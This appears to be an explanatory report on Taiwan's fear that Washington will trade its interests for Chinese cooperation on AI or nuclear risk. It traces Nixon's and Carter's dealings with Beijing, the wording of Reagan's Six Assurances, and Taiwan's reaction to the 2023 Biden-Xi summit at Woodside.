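# Taiwan's fear that the United States will trade its interests for Chinese cooperation on AI or nuclear risk

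## How the United States deals with both Taiwan and China

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.2 million people off the coast of China. The People's Republic of China claims the island as its territory but has never ruled it. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has had no official relations with its government since 1979. When American and Chinese leaders discuss artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons or Taiwan itself, no Taiwanese official takes part. Since long before any talks about AI, many people in Taipei, Taiwan's capital, have feared that in exchange for China's cooperation, an American president will concede something that matters to Taiwan, such as a smaller arms sale, new wording on independence or a retreat from some other commitment.

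### Taiwan's status

The dispute began with the Chinese civil war. The Republic of China (ROC), which revolutionaries founded on the mainland in 1912, took control of Taiwan from Japan in 1945. In 1949 the Communists won the war and established the People's Republic of China (PRC), and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan, where it still uses that name. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Taiwan* (2026) recounts that the United States kept recognizing the ROC as the legal government of China for three more decades. In 1954 it signed a treaty to defend the island. It switched recognition to the PRC on January 1, 1979, and the treaty ended a year later.

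Taiwan's politics have changed a good deal since then. The Kuomintang, the party that brought the ROC government to the island, ruled under martial law until 1987. Voters first elected a president directly in 1996.

Under Beijing's *one-China principle*, there is only one China, Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and the PRC is China's sole legal government. Under the American *one-China policy*, Washington has official relations with Beijing and unofficial relations with Taipei, and takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan. The difference depends on the wording of the joint communiqué of December 1978, in which the United States "recognizes" the PRC as the government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) points out that acknowledging a position does not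 mean endorsing it.

American officials say US policy toward Taiwan and China rests on the Taiwan Relations Act, three joint communiqués with Beijing (1972, 1978 and 1982) and the Six Assurances. The Reagan administration gave the Six Assurances to Taiwan's president in July 1982, stating what it had not agreed to or would not do in dealing with Beijing. Only the Taiwan Relations Act is a law. The rest are statements by the executive branch, which a later president can reinterpret or reword without a vote in Congress. Even a small change in wording at a summit can therefore matter a great deal in Taipei.

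### The Taiwan Relations Act and the unofficial offices

After breaking relations with Taipei, President Jimmy Carter sent Congress a bill to give unofficial ties a legal basis. Members worried about Taiwan's security and added much to the bill. The resulting *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979) commits the United States to supply the defensive arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The president and Congress must decide what to supply "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". On its face, that wording rules out considering Beijing's wishes. But the act sets no timetable or minimum, so a president can hold back a sale without missing a legal deadline.

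The act also makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan. This is a weaker commitment than the treaty it replaced. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress, and together they decide on a response, but the act does not commit American troops to fight. The uncertainty over whether they would is usually called *strategic ambiguity*. The act does not require a president to consult Taipei before negotiating with Beijing.

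The United States and Taiwan conduct day-to-day business through two de facto embassies. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) is a nonprofit corporation under contract to the State Department, and American government personnel staff its main office in Taipei. Chu and Julienne (2026) describe AIT as the primary diplomatic and security liaison between the two sides. Taiwan's counterpart in Washington is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office.

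### Who speaks for Taiwan

Three Taiwanese government bodies respond to what Washington and Beijing do. The Presidential Office speaks for the president, who leads on foreign affairs, defense and policy toward China. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs manages relations with the United States and other countries. The Mainland Affairs Council, a separate cabinet-level agency, handles relations with Beijing because Taiwan's government does not treat China as an ordinary foreign country.

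President Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in office since May 2024, says Taiwan is a sovereign country and has made cooperation with the United States a priority. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), favors lowering tensions with Beijing through engagement and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together control the legislature, so Lai cannot count on passing a defense budget.

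The KMT is divided over how close Taiwan should be to the United States. Its chair, Cheng Li-wun, met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing in April 2026. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), she seemed to favor keeping Taiwan equally distant from Washington and Beijing. Two other possible KMT candidates for president, Lu Shiow-yen and Han Kuo-yu, stressed close ties with the United States when they visited that year.

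### Kissinger's secret trip and Nixon's visit, 1971–72

On July 9, 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, on a secret trip to Beijing. Nixon wanted better relations with China partly to gain leverage over the Soviet Union. In *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement*, Burr (2002) concludes from declassified documents that Nixon could not have visited China himself without a general understanding on Taiwan.

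At his first meeting with Zhou Enlai, Henry Kissinger said that the United States was not advocating "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", and he disavowed Taiwanese independence. He committed the United States to withdrawing two-thirds of its forces from Taiwan once the Vietnam War ended. He also expected Washington and Beijing to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in Nixon's second term. Taiwan takes up about nine of the 46 pages in the American record of the meeting, though Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the subject had come up only briefly.

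Taipei heard nothing about Nixon's plan to visit China until July 15, 1971, when its ambassador in Washington, James Shen, got half an hour's notice before Nixon announced the trip on television. According to a 1971 account in Taiwan Today, an official Taiwanese publication, Shen called the agreement a "shabby deal" and said that an ally should have consulted Taipei first. Nixon had promised in the broadcast that the trip would not come at the expense of "our old friends", and he wrote to President Chiang Kai-shek that the United States would honor its military commitments. Students marched past the American embassy in Taipei with placards reading "We Oppose Secret Deals".

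In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing and expelled Chiang Kai-shek's representatives. The United States voted against the resolution but could not persuade enough other countries to do the same. Three months earlier, it had announced that President Nixon would visit Beijing.

Nixon went further in private than in public. On February 22, 1972, he affirmed to Zhou that Taiwan was part of China and said that the United States would not support any independence movement there, according to a summary of their conversation in *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972). In the communiqué at the end of the trip, the United States only acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait regarded Taiwan as part of China, and did not challenge that view. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later read the transcripts and told Carter that Nixon's promises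 were a "secret pledge", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China*.

Secretary of State William Rogers briefed Shen for an hour on March 2 and told him that the defense commitment was unaffected, Taiwan Today reported. This assurance was correct, since the treaty stayed in force for most of the decade, but Taipei could not tell from it what Nixon had told Zhou about sovereignty.

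Nancy Bernkopf Tucker argues that Nixon and Kissinger "surrendered more than was necessary", but she also faults Taipei for ignoring signs that Washington would seek better relations with Beijing. In 1965 Nixon told an American diplomat in a Taipei hotel room that the United States would have to improve those relations. Both men knew that the room was bugged and that Chiang would hear of the conversation. In Tucker's account, Nixon and Kissinger's later secrecy gave Taiwan's officials an excuse for having done so little.

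### A few hours' notice, December 1978

Carter completed the move toward recognizing Beijing that Nixon had begun. Harvey Feldman, who ran the State Department's office for Taiwan, recalled the day of the announcement in American Diplomacy's *Foreign Service Accounts from the Oral History Archives* (2019). At about 8 a.m. on December 15, 1978, when it was 9 p.m. in Taipei, he learned that he was to call Leonard Unger, the American ambassador there. Unger was to see President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, at once and tell him that Carter would announce the recognition of Beijing that evening, Washington time.

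Chiang had just under eight hours' notice of Carter's announcement, which was due at 10 a.m. Taipei time. Neal Donnelly, the embassy's public affairs officer, recalled in ADST's *The U.S. Recognizes Communist China, Not Taiwan* (2013) that a colleague reached Unger at about 11 p.m., during the American Chamber of Commerce Christmas party. It took another three hours to reach Chiang, whose aides had to wake him shortly after 2 a.m.

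Vance and Brzezinski sent Unger the message he was to deliver to Chiang in *Backchannel Message From Secretary of State Vance and the President's Assistant*. Diplomatic relations would end on January 1, and the defense treaty a year later. Other agreements would continue until the two sides could replace them. Washington would deliver the arms it had already approved, and after a one-year pause Taiwan could again buy "carefully selected defensive weapons". Unger was also to tell Chiang that the United States was "not abandoning its interest in the peace and security of the region".

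The embassy had expected the change. Its senior staff had met in September to discuss how they would work without diplomatic relations, and Unger had thought there was a good chance that he would be the last ambassador. But Taipei did not know the date or the terms and had no chance to influence them. Washington seems to have intended this. The historian Henry Tsai, quoted in the Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time* (2016), writes that Brzezinski feared Taiwan would use extra time to get Senator Jesse Helms to block the plan. Carter gave even the Senate Foreign Relations Committee only three hours' notice.

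Chiang put the armed forces on alert and canceled an election. When an American delegation arrived later that month, a crowd attacked its motorcade and smashed the car windows. Taiwan was losing its embassy in Washington, its defense treaty and the remaining American troops, who were to leave within four months.

The worst predictions did not come true. About a year later, Unger noted that China had not tried to take the island by force and that Taiwan continued to prosper. Congress, which Carter had not informed any more than he had Taipei, responded by passing the Taiwan Relations Act. Since then, Taiwan has had reason to look to Congress when it doubts a president.

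### Abandonment, entrapment and linkage

The standard terms for such fears come from the political scientist Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A state that depends on an ally risks *abandonment*. At worst the ally leaves or changes sides, but Snyder also included milder cases, in which it stays but breaks a particular promise or fails to help when its partner expects it to. The opposite risk is *entrapment*, in which an ally drags a state into a war over interests the state does not share, or shares only in part. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A protector that promises more may embolden its partner and be drawn into the partner's war, while one that promises less gives its partner more reason to fear abandonment.

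Washington and Taipei have had no formal alliance since the treaty ended, so Snyder's terms fit them only loosely. But Taiwan, as the weaker partner, does worry that its protector will drop or weaken its commitments. President Donald Trump voiced the opposite worry in May 2026, when he told Fox News that he did not want Taiwan to "go independent" and the United States to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". Strategic ambiguity is partly an attempt to manage both risks by leaving Beijing and Taipei unsure whether the United States would intervene.

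In a policy of *linkage*, progress on one issue depends on concessions on another. In July 1971, for example, Kissinger's offer to Beijing tied the withdrawal of troops from Taiwan to the end of the Vietnam War, which gave Beijing a reason to want that war over. The linkage that most worries Taipei today is a "grand bargain" in which Washington would give up commitments to Taiwan in return for Chinese concessions elsewhere. Chu and Julienne report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied in October 2025 that anyone was contemplating "walking away from Taiwan" for a better trade deal.

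Such denials are hard to check when they are made. The American government did not release most of the documents on Kissinger's secret 1971 trip until 2001.

### US-China meetings on AI and nuclear risk

Taiwan had no seat at any of these meetings:

- **November 6, 2023, Washington:** American and Chinese officials hold talks on nuclear arms control.
- **November 15, 2023, Woodside, California:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to start government talks on AI.
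- **May 14, 2024, Geneva:** Officials from both governments hold the first of those talks.
- **November 16, 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi affirm that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi meet, and their governments agree to new talks on AI safety, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
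- **September 2026, Washington:** Trump hosts Xi, and the two governments agree on a channel for AI-related incidents.

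## The Six Assurances of 1982 and what they promise

The Six Assurances came out of a negotiation between the United States and China over Taiwan, which did not take part. When Washington and Beijing established relations in 1979, they left open the question of American arms sales to the island, and China said it would raise the matter again, which it did in the autumn of 1981. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan's Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan*, Beijing pressed for a new communiqué and an end date for the sales.

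### How the assurances came about

In January 1982, David Gries, the national intelligence officer for East Asia, advised the director of central intelligence in *Limiting Arms Sales and the Taiwan Relations Act* (1982) that limiting or even ending arms sales to Taiwan would conflict with the act only if Washington drafted the language carelessly.

By the spring Beijing was threatening to downgrade relations. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted to accommodate it and eventually recommended that the United States agree to stop selling Taiwan arms, as Feldman (2007) recounts in *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today*. President Ronald Reagan did not accept the recommendation. On March 1, after a Taiwanese newspaper reported that Haig might hold sales below the level of Carter's last year, Reagan had written to his national security adviser: "We keep our promises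 to Taiwan". In May the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping asked Reagan, through the visiting Vice President George Bush, to commit to ending arms sales within a certain period.

Reagan's answer was ready by July 10, when Under Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger cabled talking points to James Lilley, the director of the American Institute in Taiwan, for a meeting with President Chiang Ching-kuo. The institute has since published the cable. Lilley was to tell Chiang that Washington was offering Beijing a ceiling on the quantity and quality of arms sold to Taiwan, and a gradual reduction in those sales. Both offers depended on China continuing to seek a peaceful settlement. Washington had refused to set an end date for the sales.

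The cable then listed five things that the United States had not agreed to and one that it would never do. These six statements became the Six Assurances. Eagleburger also gave Lilley practical news for Chiang, including an extension of Taiwan's production line for F-5E fighters and the delivery of used F-104G fighters from West Germany. Lilley was to close with a "final assurance" that American arms sales would continue, but this promise never became part of the list.

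Deng heard the offer before Chiang did. On July 12 Lilley cabled Eagleburger that he would not arrange his meeting with Chiang until Washington told him when Arthur Hummel, the American ambassador in Beijing, would see Deng. Hummel delivered the offer on the morning of July 13. Deng found "certain positive elements" in it but said it was still a considerable distance from what China required. Lilley also wrote in the cables, which are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Taiwan Arms Sales Volume II 1982*, that the assurances would go a long way toward making a joint communiqué "more palatable" in Taipei.

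Lilley passed the assurances to Chiang on July 14, orally and in Reagan's name. He followed them with two "non-papers", unsigned notes on plain paper that state a position informally. In the July 26 note, the United States said it "does not agree to the PRC's demand to have prior consultations" on arms for Taiwan. The August 16 note, from the day before the communiqué came out, reaffirmed the assurances.

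### The August 17 Communiqué

Beijing did not get an end date for arms sales. Lilley later recalled, in an account printed by the Taipei Times (2012), that Chinese negotiators "dropped all references to the termination of such arms sales". The U.S. and Chinese governments' *Joint Communique* (1982) instead contains three softer U.S. statements. The United States disclaims any "long-term policy" of selling arms to Taiwan, says that future sales will not exceed the level of the years since 1979 in quality or quantity, and says that it intends to reduce sales gradually, leading over time to a "final resolution".

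The communiqué does not define "final resolution", so Beijing could take it to mean the end of arms sales. The State Department told a Senate panel in 1982 that the phrase was not a synonym for "ultimate termination", and Eagleburger had already written to Lilley that Washington was not affirming an end to the sales even as a distant objective.

Taipei asked for permission to make the oral assurances public. According to an internal sheet in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982*, Taiwan thought this would help maintain confidence on the island. The sheet, titled "Things we have not done in joint communique", describes the assurances as six points that the communiqué does not contain. This is good evidence that the drafters meant to tell Taiwan what the communiqué had left out, at a time when rumors about it were frightening people.

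On August 17 George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, sent Lilley a reworded version for Taiwan to publish. Taipei was to present it as its own understanding, "based on information received through appropriate channels", and was not to connect it with Reagan. John Holdridge, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, included the same six points in his Senate testimony that day. He did not call them assurances or reveal that the president had given them to Chiang a month before.

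### Three official texts

The government therefore produced three versions of the assurances in under six weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) sets them side by side. The table gives the key wording of each.

| Subject | Eagleburger's cable, July 10 (for Chiang) | Shultz's cable, August 17 (for publication) | Holdridge's testimony, August 17 |
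|---|---|---|---|
| End date for arms sales | "have not agreed to set a date certain" | "has not agreed to set a date" | "did not agree to set a date certain" |
| Consulting Beijing on arms sales | "have not agreed to prior consultation" | "has not agreed to consult with the PRC" | The communiqué "should not be read to imply" such an agreement |
| Mediation between Taipei and Beijing | "have not agreed on any mediation role" | "will not play any mediation role" | "we see no mediation role" |
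| Taiwan Relations Act | "have not agreed to revise" it | "has not agreed to revise" it | "no plans to seek any such revisions" |
| Sovereignty over Taiwan | "have not agreed to take any position" | "has not altered its position" | "no change in our longstanding position" |
| Pressure on Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing | "we will never do so" | "will not exert pressure" | "nor will we attempt to exert pressure" |

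Only the promise not to push Taiwan into negotiations covers future American conduct in all three versions. Shultz's version adds another, on mediation. Holdridge's adds a weaker commitment about the future, since a government with "no plans" to revise a law may make plans later. In every version, the statements on the end date and on consultation cover only what American negotiators had refused to give Beijing by the summer of 1982.

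The assurance that the United States "has not agreed to consult with the PRC on arms ..." describes the position in 1982, so Shultz's sentence would remain true even if a later president did agree to consult. A president who pressed Taiwan to negotiate, however, would break the assurance that the United States "will not exert pressure on Taiwan to enter into negotiations", because it is a promise about future conduct.

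Many later accounts turn the consultation statement into a promise. Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026) says that the United States "will not consult with China" about arms. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* goes further, describing an assurance that Washington would not discuss the sales with Beijing at all. None of the three official texts rules out consulting Beijing or discussing the sales with it.

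Some evidence supports the stronger reading. Beijing had demanded a say over future sales, and in an unsigned set of American talking points from August 1982, Washington refused "any consultations with the Chinese on our future sales". Chiang could reasonably conclude that this refusal would last, since a temporary one would have given him little comfort. Feldman argues that such a commitment from a president stays in force until a successor formally revokes it. When the State Department released the two cables, David Stilwell, the assistant secretary for East Asia, said in *Remarks by David R. Stilwell* (2020) that the assurances "endure today". But he described only what the United States had done so far, saying that it "has not agreed to prior consultation with Beijing". Any official can truthfully repeat that statement until a president does agree.

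An administration that wants room to bargain can read the assurances narrowly by pointing to their tense, while Taipei can argue for a broader reading based on what Reagan was trying to make Chiang believe.

The versions differ on sovereignty in substance as well as tense. Eagleburger's text implies that the United States takes no position. Shultz's states only that the American position has not changed, without explaining what it was. Shultz told Lilley to explain, if anyone asked, that Washington had always used this wording in public.

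### Reagan's memo and Beijing's reading

Reagan disliked the communiqué he had approved. Lilley heard from Gaston Sigur, an aide at the National Security Council, that the president felt it had "hit him at the last minute". On August 17 Reagan signed a four-paragraph memo telling Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger how to interpret the communiqué. Reagan (1982) wrote in *Arms Sales to Taiwan* that American willingness to reduce the sales was "conditioned absolutely upon the continued commitment of China to the peaceful solution" of its differences with Taiwan. He called the link between the two a "permanent imperative" of American foreign policy. The quantity and quality of the arms were to depend entirely on the threat from China, and Taiwan was to keep its defensive strength relative to China's.

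On this reading, the communiqué's ceiling on arms sales applies only as long as China's behavior does not worsen. If China builds up its forces opposite Taiwan, the United States may sell more and better weapons than it did in 1982. Chiang had heard much the same from Lilley. According to Eagleburger's talking points, any significant move by China toward a more hostile stance would "invalidate any understanding" on arms.

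The memo is stronger than the Six Assurances in one respect, because it says what the United States will do. But it was Reagan's secret instruction to two cabinet members, not a promise to Taiwan. John Bolton declassified it on August 30, 2019, in one of his last acts as Trump's national security adviser. Its contents had been known for years, though skeptics had asked why the White House could not find the original.

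Beijing reads the communiqué as a commitment to reduce and eventually end arms sales. Its foreign ministry called the document an "agreement" on the day it appeared, and the Heritage Foundation's *Determining U.S. Relations with China* (1987) reports that Beijing held that it overrode the Taiwan Relations Act. In 2019 Chinese officials said a sale of F-16V fighters violated the communiqué. People briefed on preparations for Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington expected him to cite it again in asking Trump to halt the sales, according to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026).

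The communiqué's text gives Beijing some support, because it never says outright that the reductions in arms sales depend on China's conduct. China declares a "fundamental policy" of striving for peaceful reunification in a paragraph that begins by calling Taiwan an internal affair. Two paragraphs later, the United States makes its statements on arms "having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides". The American argument that the communiqué contains a condition rests largely on that phrase. According to the August 1982 talking points, the Chinese had refused to link arms sales to their peaceful intentions, but the Americans insisted on the link.

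Yet Beijing cannot fairly say that Washington hid its view, because Reagan's public statement on August 17 said that arms sales would continue in accordance with the Taiwan Relations Act and "with the full expectation" that China's approach would remain peaceful. The two governments issued a joint communiqué and immediately explained it in incompatible ways.

For some years Washington acted as though the ceiling on arms sales mattered. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, from the early 1980s to 2001 officials grouped sales to Taiwan into annual "buckets" and calculated their values to show a decline from year to year.

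### Standing in American law

The cables from Eagleburger and Shultz stayed classified for almost 38 years. Until 2020 the only official text was scattered through Holdridge's testimony, and inaccurate lists circulated instead. One widely copied list included a promise that the United States "would not formally recognize Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan". No official text contains that promise, but members of Congress cited it in House resolutions introduced in seven Congresses.

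In 2016 both chambers of Congress approved resolutions quoting Holdridge's words and urged the president and the State Department to affirm the assurances "publicly, proactively, and consistently". Such resolutions do not have the force of law. According to the Taipei Times (2020), National Security Adviser Robert O'Brien declassified the cables on July 16, 2020, and the government released them on August 31. Since then, American administrations have named the assurances when explaining the one-China policy.

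Congress has mentioned the Six Assurances in 11 laws since 2017, including the nine annual defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2018 through 2026. In all but the first of those nine, the mention comes in a "sense of Congress" provision, which records what members think without requiring anyone to act. The 2018 defense act and the Taiwan Assurance Act of 2020 go a little further, declaring it American policy to reinforce commitments to Taiwan in a way "consistent with" the assurances. The Asia Reassurance Initiative Act of 2018 makes it policy to "faithfully enforce" existing commitments, but it also names the three communiqués, including the one in which the United States said it would reduce arms sales.

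None of the 11 laws states the assurances as rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress passed the laws without settling how far the assurances, which are worded in the past tense, should guide future policy. A bill now before Congress, the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, would address this.

The assurances are not a treaty either. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Senate never voted on the assurances. The two sides also signed nothing. An American official read six statements aloud to the president of a government that Washington no longer recognized, and Taiwan promised nothing in return. Shultz then tried to keep Reagan's name off the public version. *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying U.S.-China ties*, an Associated Press article published by PBS, calls them "nonbinding" principles.

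Spoken or one-sided declarations can sometimes bind a state under international law. The Heritage Foundation study cites two international court rulings, one from 1933 that held Norway to an oral statement about Greenland and one from 1974 that held France to its public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests. The legal question is whether the government meant to bind itself, which would be hard to show for the Six Assurances because Washington gave them in confidence and worded them mostly in the past tense.

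The 1982 communiqué is no more binding than the Six Assurances. Holdridge told Congress that year that it was "not a treaty or an agreement", and the State Department's legal adviser said that it could not bind any future president. This helps Taiwan when Beijing cites the communiqué, but the same reasoning weakens the assurances, which also came from a single administration. The Taiwan Relations Act protects Taiwan better than the assurance about consultation does, because under the Act Taiwan's needs alone should decide what arms it receives.

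### Three hypothetical cases

A president who listens to China's leader complain about arms sales and then decides alone breaks none of the three texts, which don't address hearing complaints. The officials who wrote them heard many such complaints. In August 1982 Beijing asked Washington to delay notifying Congress about the F-5E fighters, and Shultz reported the request to Reagan and advised against granting it. American officials still rely on the distinction between listening to Beijing and deciding with it. Asked about Trump's conversation with Xi, Michael DeSombre, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told a House committee in June 2026 that Beijing always raised arms sales. He said that discussing them was not "in any way a deviation from the Six Assurances", as Sim (2026) reported in *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*.

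If a president negotiated the size of an arms package with Beijing, he would undermine the purpose of the Six Assurances, though a lawyer could say that nothing in the 1982 wording forbids it and that Reagan's own diplomats spent months negotiating with Beijing over the general level of sales. Settling a particular package with Beijing before approving it is plainly prior consultation, which Reagan told Chiang he had not agreed to. It would also defeat the memo's rule that the threat from China should determine what Taiwan receives, and it would be hard to reconcile with the Taiwan Relations Act.

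Where an actual conversation falls between these two cases depends on what the leaders said. Guo (2026), in *Six Assurances and Trump's Arms Sale Policy toward Taiwan*, finds strong arguments on both sides of the dispute over Trump's remarks about talking to Xi. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's judgment depends on details that neither government has disclosed.

A president can also reduce an arms package without consulting Beijing. Feldman observed in 2007 that Washington tended to choose weapons for Taiwan partly by what Beijing would tolerate. The assurances do not prevent this, nor do they prevent a long delay, since delaying one sale does not set a date for ending them all.

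The Six Assurances do not prevent a president from signing an agreement with China on AI or nuclear weapons without telling Taiwan. The one statement about consultation is about consulting Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan, and no statement requires Washington to consult Taiwan on anything. The assurances promise Taiwan no seat at talks between the United States and China, no advance notice of an agreement and no say over its terms.

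The closest the United States came to promising Taiwan information was outside the Six Assurances. Eagleburger's cable said that Washington would give Chiang intelligence briefings on China's military production and deployments. The July 26 note repeated the offer, but the August 16 note said only that the United States would keep watching. The August note also contained the broadest statement in the exchange, that Washington would do nothing to jeopardize the ability of Taiwan's people to deal with "this matter" in their own way. The matter was Taiwan's dispute with Beijing, and only a very generous reading would extend the statement to an agreement about AI safety.

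The assurances would matter if the president conceded Taiwan's interests to secure the AI agreement. A promise to Beijing to press Taipei into political talks would break the sixth assurance outright. A new American position on sovereignty would depart from the fifth, and an end date for arms sales would depart from the first. But each assurance covers a specific concession, and there is no general ban on trading Taiwan's interests for Chinese cooperation.

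In 2007, Randall Schriver, a former State Department official, proposed adding such a rule. He listed six new assurances, which Feldman endorsed as a supplement to the old ones. Under them, the United States would not "co-manage" Taiwan with China and would never try to win Beijing's favor "by making sacrifices in its relationship with Taiwan".

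## The Woodside summit of 2023 and Taiwan's reaction

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met for about four hours on November 15, 2023, at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, a year after their last meeting, in Bali. Artificial intelligence was new to the agenda, and Taiwan was two months away from a presidential election. If Washington was going to trade a concession on Taiwan for Chinese cooperation on AI, this was its first real opportunity.

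### Reports of a ban on AI weapons

On the Saturday before the summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, raised hopes of a major agreement. Citing two unnamed sources, it reported that the two presidents were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads.

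Specialists doubted that the two governments would agree to limit their use of AI. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) pointed out that neither had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit, and American law arguably prevents a president from accepting one without Congress. Xi had come to California for a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Matt Murray, the American ambassador to APEC, told reporters beforehand that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI.

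A narrower promise about nuclear weapons seemed more likely. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, called human control over them "the lowest-hanging fruit". But Washington had just had trouble getting other governments to accept the same idea. Its declaration on military AI, published in February 2023, had originally included such a commitment. Two days before the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that the United States had removed the passage to avoid discouraging other states from endorsing the declaration.

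By the eve of the summit, people expected little more than a channel for talks. The newsletter writer Bill Bishop, quoted in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*, thought Beijing wanted one "to complain about tech controls".

Biden and Xi announced no pledge on autonomous weapons or nuclear command, and neither government's readout mentions one. Two weeks later, *The Biden-Xi Meeting at Woodside* (van der Wees, 2023), an analysis for the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, still listed talks on AI in nuclear command among the summit's reported results.

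### What the two presidents agreed

Biden announced three results of the summit at his news conference (White House, *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California*, 2023). China would act against exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing many Americans. The American and Chinese militaries would resume direct contact. Experts from both countries would meet "to discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence".

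The written versions add little about AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement to hold such talks. Neither readout gives a date or an agenda for the talks, and neither government accepted a limit on the AI it could build or use. Beijing wanted the talks too, and in its readout Xi named AI as an area of common interest between the two countries.

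The military contacts were more closely connected to Taiwan. China had cut them off in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited the island, as the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, November 17, 2023* (2023) notes. Biden had made restoring them a goal of the meeting. If the United States made a concession on Taiwan policy for any of the three results, it was more likely for the military contacts than for a promise to talk about AI.

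### What each side said about Taiwan

According to the American readout, Biden told Xi that the one-China policy had not changed, that the United States opposed unilateral changes to the status quo from either side, and that it expected a peaceful resolution. He also called for restraint in China's military activity around the Taiwan Strait. Van der Wees considered this call for restraint a new element in an otherwise familiar text.

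According to the Chinese readout, Xi called Taiwan the most important and most sensitive issue between the two countries. He asked the United States to "stop arming Taiwan" and to support "China's peaceful reunification", which he said was unstoppable. Beijing also reported that Biden had repeated five commitments from the Bali meeting, including that the United States did not support Taiwan independence.

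The White House left that commitment out of its own readout because each government published the part of the conversation that suited it. The commitment was hardly a hidden concession, since American officials had told reporters six days earlier that Biden would try to reaffirm it.

The Taipei Times' *Peace in Strait important, Biden tells Xi* carries a senior American official's fuller account. Xi said he preferred peaceful "reunification" but then immediately discussed the conditions under which China could use force. When Biden said the United States was determined to maintain peace and stability, Xi replied that he had nothing against peace, but that the two countries would eventually have to "move towards resolution". Biden said Washington would continue to arm Taiwan. Xi also denied planning military action against the island in 2027 or 2035, dates he said he kept seeing in American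 reports.

The United States came closest to a retreat at Biden's news conference, when a reporter asked whether the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had altered his commitment to defend Taiwan. Biden had said four times as president that he would defend it, but this time he answered only that the one-China policy was "not going to change". Wen-Chin Wu, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, doubted that the answer would affect Taiwanese confidence in the United States, since it was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative (Moriyasu 2023, *Xi comment on 'resolving' Taiwan raises concern, Taipei scholars say*).

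### The government's thanks

Taiwan's government reacted with relief. On November 16, foreign ministry spokesman Jeff Liu offered Biden "appreciation and sincere thanks" for publicly supporting peace and stability in the strait, according to the Central News Agency's *Taiwan thanks Biden for supporting status quo in meeting with Xi* (2023). Liu quoted the White House readout on unilateral changes to the status quo, peaceful resolution of cross-strait differences and Chinese military restraint. He said Taiwan would keep strengthening its defenses and its security partnership with the United States.

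The ministry treated Biden's remarks as one more in a series of public statements. Taiwan Today's *MOFA welcomes Biden’s continued support of cross-strait peace* (2023) lists others from that year, including statements by the G7 and by the American, Japanese and South Korean leaders at Camp David.

President Tsai Ing-wen's office said it was "pleased and grateful" that the United States had repeated its position, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan "Glad US Reaffirms Position on Taiwan Strait Stability"*. Its spokesperson, Olivia Lin, also told China not to take military action in the strait or interfere in Taiwan's elections. A week later, the Mainland Affairs Council said the leaders' comments showed that a peaceful status quo was in every country's interest, according to Focus Taiwan's *Biden-Xi meeting shows status quo benefits all countries* (2023).

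### Xi's denial and the election campaign

Taiwan's newspapers and politicians were far more interested in Xi's denial that he was planning an invasion. The denial dominated the headlines, according to The Star's *Xi denies 2027 Taiwan invasion plans* (2023). Liu told FTV News that the government had never speculated about whether or when China would invade and would keep preparing regardless.

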